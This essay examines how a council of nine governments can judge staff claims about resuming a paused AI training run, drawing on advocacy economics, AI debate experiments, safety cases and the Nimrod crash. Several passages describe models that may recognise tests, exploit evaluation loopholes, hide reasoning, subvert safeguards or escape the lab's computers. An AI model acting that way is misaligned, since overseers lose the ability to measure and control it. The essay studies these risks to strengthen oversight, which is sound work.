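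The council can reason this way only if it knows that the test exists and what the staff want, and most delegates don't know that labs run intermediate tests. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties isn't generally enough to inform a decision-maker who lacks such knowledge. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each fact then has some party that gains from revealing it.

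Suppose a second team has the job of arguing that the run should stay stopped, and can read the lab's test log. Management's paper gives only the score of 31. The second team's reply adds the earlier score of 12, so any delegate can see how fast the model is improving without first having to suspect that something was left out.

Now suppose the second team comes from a company that will get early access to the finished model. The team reads the same log and finds the same score of 12, but it also wants the run to resume, so it leaves that score out. The delegates get two papers that report 31 and recommend resuming. They will probably feel more confident than they did with one paper, even though the second told them nothing new.

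Even teams that disagree about the vote may share an interest in hiding a flaw. If the opposing team helped design the break-in test, neither side will be eager to say that the test's answer format is faulty.

### Opinions that nobody can check

A delegate can look up a test score in a log but may have no way to verify an expert's opinion. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. In the earlier training-run example, advice from staff who wanted a run 0.1 too large left the council with an average loss of 0.031. A second expert who wanted it 0.2 too large couldn't reduce that loss.

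If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. One statement from each doesn't reveal everything they know, but Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may. The council should therefore let management answer the opposing team in writing before the vote.

These results depend on the second expert hearing the first. If two experts who both want a larger run must each name a scale at the same time, the council can promise to adopt the lower one. Suppose the right scale is 0.5. If one expert says 0.5, the other gains nothing by saying 0.6 and would lose by saying 0.4. Each therefore has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. But they could also agree beforehand to say 0.6, which would be easy for two teams that see each other regularly.

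### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral adviser

So far we have assumed that the experts already have their evidence, but usually somebody has to find it first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans may be easier to motivate to do this than one neutral adviser. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why. Contracts can't easily reward good evidence, because outsiders can't verify its quality. The reward has to depend instead on the decision, which outsiders can observe and verify, and evidence for one side cancels out evidence for the other.

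Suppose the council has three options: resume the run fully, keep it stopped, or allow a short stretch with daily tests. It chooses the short stretch if it hears no evidence, or evidence on both sides. An adviser can search for signs of danger and for signs of safety. Each search costs €10,000 and has a 30% chance of finding something. The adviser gets a bonus if the council chooses either of the other two options.

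An adviser who makes only one search gets the bonus 30% of the time. If she makes both, she gets it when exactly one of them succeeds, which happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search raises her chances by only 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about €83,000 to make that search worthwhile. The council then pays €35,000 on average for €20,000 worth of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would not raise her chances at all, and no bonus would be large enough to persuade her to make it.

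Each of the two advocates makes one search and gets a bonus only if the council decides in her favor. That happens 21% of the time, when she finds something and her opponent doesn't. A bonus of about €48,000 covers her work, and the council pays the two advocates a total of €20,000 on average. *Partisan Advocates*, which also considers contracts that pay for information, likewise finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

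Few councils would pay bonuses like these, but concern for reputation can have a similar effect. A neutral assessor who reports that the evidence points both ways may look as if she hasn't done much.

The advocates may also give up too early. Suppose management quickly finds strong evidence that the run is safe. The opposing team can then achieve the middle option at best, which earns it nothing, so it stops looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the council therefore has to reward the middle option as well, and will sometimes pay an advocate who did no work. The council can avoid much of this by having the two sides search in turn and setting the second side's reward after seeing what the first has found. But that takes longer, or gives each side less time to search. In ten days, the opposing team might get six and management two for its rebuttal, leaving the delegates two to read and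 vote.

The theory also assumes that the decision-maker understands the evidence once somebody presents it. A lay decision-maker would understand the score of 12, but not an argument about why the model stopped one step from the end.

### Choosing between experts as a novice

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks whether a layperson can have good reasons for believing one expert over another without first becoming an expert. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson judge experts in the same way, though some of them are much less useful when the experts disagree about an unreleased model.

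| Evidence about the experts | What a delegate can still use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments and replies | Whether one side leaves an objection unanswered | A way to tell a good answer from a smooth one |
| How many other experts agree | Very little | Outside experts who have seen the model |
| Appraisals of their ability, including credentials | Past jobs, or results on reports with planted mistakes | Many people qualified to do the appraising |
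| Their interests and biases | Who pays them and what they gain | Little, because this doesn't depend on the model |
| Their track records | Predictions about tests that the lab then runs | A record of predictions about rare disasters |

Philosophers disagree about how much weight a lay person should give to the number of experts who hold a view. Goldman argues that further experts add nothing if they would have agreed with the first whatever the truth was, as a guru's followers do. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. For instance, an engineer who adopts a colleague's view has at least judged that colleague worth following. In the lab, though, ten researchers who all rely on the same AI-written summary of the near misses should count for little more than one.

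Knowing the experts' interests also helps a delegate less than usual. Both teams are partisan by design, so she learns that she should discount both teams' claims, but not by how much.

Track records are the most promising evidence. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. The two teams could each write down how many of the 22 near misses the model will complete with a different answer format. Management might say at most three, and the opposing team at least 15. If the testers then run the model and it completes 17, the delegates can see that the opposing team was right without understanding answer formats.

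A novice still needs some skill to use these clues. An expert with a superb record on coding tests may know little about break-ins, and someone has to decide whether the two are similar enough for the record to count. The delegates and both teams could agree in advance on which predictions will count.

### Juries in the laboratory

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, used maths problems from an American college entrance exam to study advice from competing experts. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, winning 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. Before each problem, the researchers showed the correct answer to two other participants, who then each recommended an answer. One of these "experts" gained when those choosing were right, and the other gained when they were wrong. Those choosing did not know which expert was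 which.

The listeners did better than people who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. They did better because the experts told the truth often enough and the listeners trusted them when they agreed. Small penalties for lying could help as much as large ones, and combining a penalty with a threat of verification made the experts much more honest. When the experts could give each other reasons, they always recommended different answers, yet listeners still did better than when the experts gave none.

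Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, found limits to the benefit of competing testimony, which alone didn't bring unsophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones. Most delegates would be in the unsophisticated group.

Experiments closer to real trials are less encouraging. According to Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence*, a summary of jury research, cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed methods. An opposing expert who points out the flaws seems to make them more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. In the nine-government lab, general scepticism would favour the opposing team, because the run stays stopped if the council can't decide. If the run resumed by default, the same indecision would favour management.

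### Debates between people and between AI systems

AI researchers also study debate, because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The usual experiment compares a debate between two experts with "consultancy", in which the judge questions one expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges to choose between two answers to questions about stories they hadn't read. The experts were people who had read the story and could show the judge verified quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a debate and 74% after hearing one expert. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with one expert.

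In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues used AI systems as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, up from 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because the truth was easier to defend with quotations.

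The lone expert in Michael and colleagues' study argued for the right answer only half the time, by design. The lab's staff should do better. Suppose 80 of every 100 papers they write are sound. A council that always followed them would be right 80 times. If it instead used a debate that was right 84% of the time, on sound and unsound papers alike, it would be right only 4 more times, but it would wrongly follow about 3 papers instead of 20 and wrongly reject about 13 sound ones. That change is worthwhile if the staff are asking for permission to do something dangerous.

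The evidence that debate helps is weaker when the judge lacks skill than when the judge lacks facts. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues used AI models as both debaters and judges, and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one side, on every kind of task when the adviser's side was chosen at random. But debate clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on the other tasks, which are more like an expertise gap because the judge had the same material as the debaters but less ability.

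In an earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi, Perez and colleagues gave judges limited access to a passage and one written argument for each answer. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. Many of the people judging the claims already held firm opinions on them. Debate improved participants' accuracy by about 10% more than a single AI adviser did, though it helped people who began with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics.

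A harder problem is that a dishonest debater can make an argument of a hundred plausible steps, one of which is false. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the false step in time, which looks to a judge like losing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by having one debater break the claim into parts and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Whether real arguments meet that condition is an open question.

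These are all early results. The judges had little at stake, and the researchers knew the right answers. Nobody has yet tested whether nine diplomats can judge a debate about an AI model's failed break-ins.

### The science court that never sat

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an American research laboratory, proposed a court for scientific disputes. A presidential advisory group he chaired developed the idea in 1976. Advocates for each side would list the facts they relied on, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields would hear evidence on the disputed facts and publish its conclusions. The panel would not recommend policy, which Kantrowitz wanted to leave to elected leaders.

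*Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (Casper and Wellstone, 1978) describes how Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota tried to hold a science court in 1977, when farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across their land. Perpich wanted the hearing to cover the line's effects on health. The farmers also wanted to discuss whether the line was needed and why it had to cross their farms. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the utilities finished the line.

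The attempt failed before any scientist testified, because choosing the question would have settled much of the dispute. Management of a joint lab might want to debate whether the answer format lowered the score, while its opponents would want to ask whether the break-in test measures the right danger. The founding agreement should therefore let each side add one question.

Kantrowitz's exchange of facts would be useful even without a court. A delegate can rely fairly safely on a list of statements that both teams accept, for the same reason that listeners trusted the two experts when they agreed. The teams could dispute a safety case, whose separate claims would make the list easier to draw up.

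### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts challenge his agency's annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Three panels, known together as Team B, had access to the same secret intelligence as the CIA's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired the best-known panel, which dealt with Soviet intentions. That panel's own report stated that the organisers had picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

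Pipes thought this was the purpose of the exercise, because he believed the CIA's analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. A challenger has to be free to argue one side, but nobody invited a panel to argue that the CIA was exaggerating the threat. The agency's analysts were trying to write a balanced estimate, not to win a debate. Many of the analysts were also young, while the other side included famous former officials.

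Suppose one expert honestly estimates a 30% chance that the model is over the limit, and an advocate argues for 80%. A council that splits the difference arrives at 55%. It would have ended up closer to the truth if it had heard two advocates who exaggerated equally in opposite directions.

Some of Team B's reasoning was also impossible to refute. The team found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the navy might already have deployed such a system. The team also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that, according to Cahn's 1993 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *Team B*. Not every panel did so badly. The CIA had also made large errors, including underestimates of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s.

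No neutral judge decided between the two reports. Accounts of the exercise reached newspapers within months, and opponents of arms control used its conclusions for years. A government that loses the vote on a training run could leak the opposing team's paper in the same way. The council could make a leak less tempting by publishing both papers, with secrets removed, on a date fixed before the vote.

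### Who would pay for the other side?

The council should choose the opposing team itself and pay it from the members' contributions, as with other outside assessors. Four people at €300,000 each would cost €1.2 million a year, or 0.6% of the budget of a lab that spends €200 million.

The council also shouldn't fill the team with people who always want to stop, as the organisers of Team B in effect did. The team could instead argue against whatever management recommends, which would usually mean arguing for a stop. But if management recommended abandoning a run that was probably safe, the team would have to argue for continuing.

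Finding the members involves a trade-off that Park and Squintani (2024) analyse for political leaders in *The Choice of Political Advisors*. One adviser shares the leader's aims but has imprecise information, or much the same information as the leader. Another is more biased but knows something new. An official from a national AI institute would be the first kind of adviser, and a researcher from a rival lab the second. A rival could also learn the joint lab's secrets, so the council would do better to give the official more information. A month working beside the testers might be enough to show her which parts of the record to doubt.

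The team also needs the complete test log, a copy of the model to test inside the lab's secure building, and processors to run it on. A right to request these from management would be too weak, because a three-day delay would use up half of the team's six days. The founding agreement could give the team permanent access and reserve, say, 1% of the lab's processors for its tests.

The members' own eagerness for the model may be harder to guard against. If seven of the nine governments want the run to resume, they can cut the opposing team's funding or not ask for its paper. Any two governments should therefore be able to demand a paper, with all nine sharing the cost, and the council should set the team's budget for several years at a time, before anyone knows which run it will oppose.

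## Safety arguments that a non-specialist can test

Management and an opposing team will argue about different things unless they dispute the same written claims. Operators in several dangerous industries set out such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

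*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever has to decide. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Showing that the staff followed the rules or used the best available tests isn't enough, because a team can do both and still build something dangerous.

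| Part | What it contains | In the nine-government lab |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer wants the reader to accept | The run can resume for a week without the model reaching the limit of 50 |
| Argument | The steps that lead from the evidence to the claim | The model completes 31 tasks and gains about ten a week, so it will complete about 41 |
| Evidence | Results that someone else can inspect | The record of 100 attempts, and the earlier score of 12 |
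| Assumptions | What must be true for the argument to work, though nobody has shown it | The model lacked the skill for the last step in the 22 near misses |
| Scope | The conditions under which the claim holds | This model, without internet access, for seven days |

A delegate should look at the assumptions first, because there the staff's judgment replaces evidence. She can learn from the scope when the council's approval expires. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the safety case allows for a year of better tools and prompts and for some further training, and the developer has to write a new case once the model goes beyond that.

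### From reactors to training runs

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI. It sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the lab's controls would stop it, the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, or AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe. A break-in score bears directly on the first kind. The fourth would require nine diplomats to rely on one AI system's judgment of another.

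Buhl and colleagues sketched a case of the first kind, an "inability argument", in which the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in ten million a year. They offer this objective only as an illustration. To be 95% confident of that figure from experience alone, someone would have to watch the system for about 30 million years without such an event. In practice, the developer would have to argue for the figure step by step, and the argument could be no more reliable than its weakest step.

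Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since built on work by Clymer and colleagues, producing a template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause harm through cyberattacks and a sketch of an argument that controls keep a system safe.

OpenAI has applied the idea to the kind of decision the nine governments face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. The Indian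 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was reporting that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI safety cases take their name from that field but not enough of its method. Most amount to the claim that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but their case for an engine also rests on design decisions they made years earlier to reduce the danger. Besides asking for the test score, the nine delegates could ask their lab's staff what they have done to make this run safer.

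Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in a published safety argument about cyberattacks. The evidence appears directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. A specialist might supply the missing reasoning from memory, but a delegate can't, so she needs it written out.

### Legible is not the same as simple

Suppose the argument for resuming a run is that the model completed 31 of 100 tasks and the limit is 50. Anyone can follow this argument, but a delegate can't test it because it leaves unstated the assumption it depends on, that the model can't do the tasks it failed.

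A legible argument is usually longer. It shows the reader which step the case depends on and what would overturn it. If only the answer format stopped the model in 19 of the 22 near misses, the model has already reached the limit. After another week of training, which should bring the score to about 41, nine such near misses would be enough to reach it. The delegate still doesn't know what stopped the model, but she knows that the whole case depends on the reason, and she can ask how the staff would find out.

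The claims that Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI show how much a reader can get from structure alone. According to thezvi, a team of six will spend four months on them:

- Training did not encourage the models to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

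The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be weak evidence that there weren't any. A reader can see this without knowing anything about machine learning, and can then ask about the fourth claim first.

A lab could check whether non-specialists can understand its papers before it needs them. It could give a few ministry officials a paper about an old test, let them read for twenty minutes, and ask each to identify the step most likely to fail and explain how that failure would affect the conclusion. If most of them can't, the staff should rewrite the paper. Asking the officials whether the paper was clear would be a much worse check, because they would easily pass a simple argument whether or not they could test it.

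But the staff decide which assumptions to show, and a tidy diagram draws attention to the weaknesses it includes. Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research, has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects", or how they affect people's thinking, and would rather have developers focus on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion will tend to look for support for it. His objection is strongest when the staff decide what they want before they start writing.

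### What a test can establish

A break-in during a fair test shows that the model can break into that system, but a failure may only reflect the testers' methods. The score of 31 is therefore a minimum, unless the model cheated. The staff treat it as a maximum when they say the capability is "below the agreed limit".

Many evaluators openly acknowledge these limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to learn much about how a model will behave outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks nobody knows how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

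Testing is also getting harder as models become better at recognising it. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress. A joint lab could report that figure beside the test score. If the model appeared to recognise the test in 60 of the 100 attempts, a delegate would have reason to doubt the score but could not say how far off it was.

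Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that test results are among the best available evidence on the safety of AI models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Because this claim covers only current systems, a council would need to hear whether it holds for each new one.

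A more ordinary limit on testing is time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the model Astra before its public release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. A standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A paper for the council should therefore state how long each test took and what the testers had no time to try.

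### The aircraft with a safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from the 2009 report that the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave wrote for the government, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people working on it assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and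 30% "Unclassified". One hazard in both groups was a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct.

A minister couldn't have judged the risk from that duct but could have asked how many hazards were still open. The ministry's own team didn't know the number. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems' representatives gave the customer the impression that the work was complete and didn't disclose how much was unfinished.

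The safety case may have been worse than having none. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how it created a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the real dangers. The consultancy fees for one version exceeded £3 million.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later called this "paper safety". The failings he listed included bureaucratic length, obscure language, a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only whether the contractor had followed the process. Most of these could describe the forty-page paper the nine delegates received. The prior assumption of safety is harder to see in the text, but management is likely to share it after months of training in which nothing went wrong.

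A lab can write good documents and still be careless. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained his reasons in an essay in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the culture of moving quickly from one launch to the next rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

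There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016), who reviewed the method for possible use in healthcare, mention studies that found a lack of evidence for it as a regulatory tool. Buhl and colleagues concede this but note that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners' confidence may be a poor guide, since those on the Nimrod project might have said the same in 2005, a year before one of the aircraft crashed.

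### Writing the doubts down

Haddon-Cave's best-known remedy was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of confirming safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says he wanted them to be succinct, home-grown (written by the people who run the system, not a contractor), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech, published as Judiciary of England and Wales' *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. But the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues.

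Clymer and colleagues revived the idea in another form, suggesting that reviewers consider a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but that doesn't show that combining the two is a bad idea. For a council that can't find the flaws in an argument itself, a second document about those flaws, which an opposing team could write, seems more useful than a single document by people who promise to be self-critical.

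OpenAI's guidelines contain something close to this. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might undermine the case, the company must immediately start a plan to pause all affected runs.

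The reviewers who hold these vetoes all work for the company that wants the run to finish. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the company's board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all. He considers the guidelines a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One reason for doubt is that a list of safeguards covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

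Independent review can also become a formality, as it did with the Nimrod's independent adviser. OpenAI's four outside assessors should have better material to work with. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers. The nine governments could require any reviewer to sign a short statement of the hours worked, the results reproduced and the questions left open, so that a reviewer who had only read the paper would have to say so.

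The lab could also keep a register of its doubts, listing who holds each one, what test would settle it and how long that test would take. The council could then follow a rule that needs no expertise: it won't vote while there is an open doubt that could change the decision and that the staff could settle in the time left. Only the person who raised a doubt, or a reviewer outside management, should be able to close it, so that management can't reduce the number of open doubts without resolving them.

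### What readers make of "very unlikely"

If the testers resolve most of the doubts and write that the model is "very unlikely" to be over the limit, nine delegates may take those words to mean nine different probabilities.

Budescu, Broomell and Por studied this problem in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). The panel gives its terms fixed meanings, such as a probability above 90% for "very likely" and below 10% for "very unlikely". The researchers showed volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the panel had in mind. The volunteers' answers were consistently too close to 50%. They also differed widely, partly according to the volunteers' politics and prior beliefs about climate change. A delegate who is eager for the finished model might likewise find "unlikely" more reassuring than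 a worried one does.

Some volunteers saw the numerical range in the sentence, next to the words. This brought their answers closer to the intended meaning and to one another, regardless of their politics. It also worked better than a separate table of definitions.

A larger study by Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Adding numbers also made readers of different languages agree more closely, which should matter to a council whose members read its papers in translation.

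Numbers also matter if the governments have set a limit on the risk they will accept, such as 5%. The climate panel's term "very unlikely" covers both 2% and 8%, which would lead to opposite votes under that limit.

The experiments tested only whether readers understood what the authors meant, so they don't show whether the authors were right. A figure of 2% can also look like a measurement when it is the judgment of a few testers. The paper should therefore state how much the testers' estimates differ and what result would change them.

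### One page for nine governments

The staff could attach the forty pages and the full test record to a paper for the council, and give a page reference for every figure so that advisers can check each one.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the run resume for seven days, followed by a new test? The council can instead keep it stopped, or return to the version of two weeks ago, which completed 12 tasks. |
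| If the council does nothing | The run stays stopped. We have a saved copy, so a later restart loses time but no work. |
| Main claim | The model completes 31 of 100 break-ins and will complete about 41 after seven days. The limit is 50. |
| Weakest assumption | In 22 failures the model stopped one step from the end. We assume that it lacked the skill, but we have checked only four by hand. If the answer format stopped it in 19, it has reached the limit already. If in nine, it will do so within seven days. We can rerun all 22 in two days. |
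| Dissent | Two of our five testers blame the answer format. They expect the model to complete at least 15 of the 22 in a rerun. Management expects three at most. |
| Chance of error | 30% that the model has reached the limit now (the testers' estimates range from 10% to 60%), and 40% that it will have done so after seven days. |
| Can we reverse it? | We can reverse a stop at any time. We can reverse a restart unless someone steals the model or it gets out of our computers. |
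| For the governments to judge | How large a chance of passing the limit is acceptable for a week of progress? No test can answer this. |

Management shouldn't write all of it. The dissenting testers should write their own entry, and assessors who report to the council should estimate the error. The founding agreement should fix the headings in advance so that staff can't drop the one that covers a bad result. If the governments have already agreed on an acceptable risk, the last entry should simply state it.

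The page has room for only one assumption, and the staff may have picked the wrong one as the weakest. It also can't include a doubt that nobody in the lab has had, such as whether the test measures the right danger. The central banks' scenarios have the same weakness, and the attached record and the opposing team are meant partly to make up for it.

If a paper states only that a dangerous capability has appeared but is below the agreed limit, a delegate can only trust or distrust the staff. If she reads the longer version, she will probably notice that the staff could settle the main disagreement with a two-day rerun, and that she has ten days before the vote in which to ask for it.

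If the council ordered it and the model completed 17 of the 22, its score would rise to 48. The short paper would still be accurate, because 48 is below the limit of 50, but at its recent pace the model would reach the limit less than two days after the run resumed.
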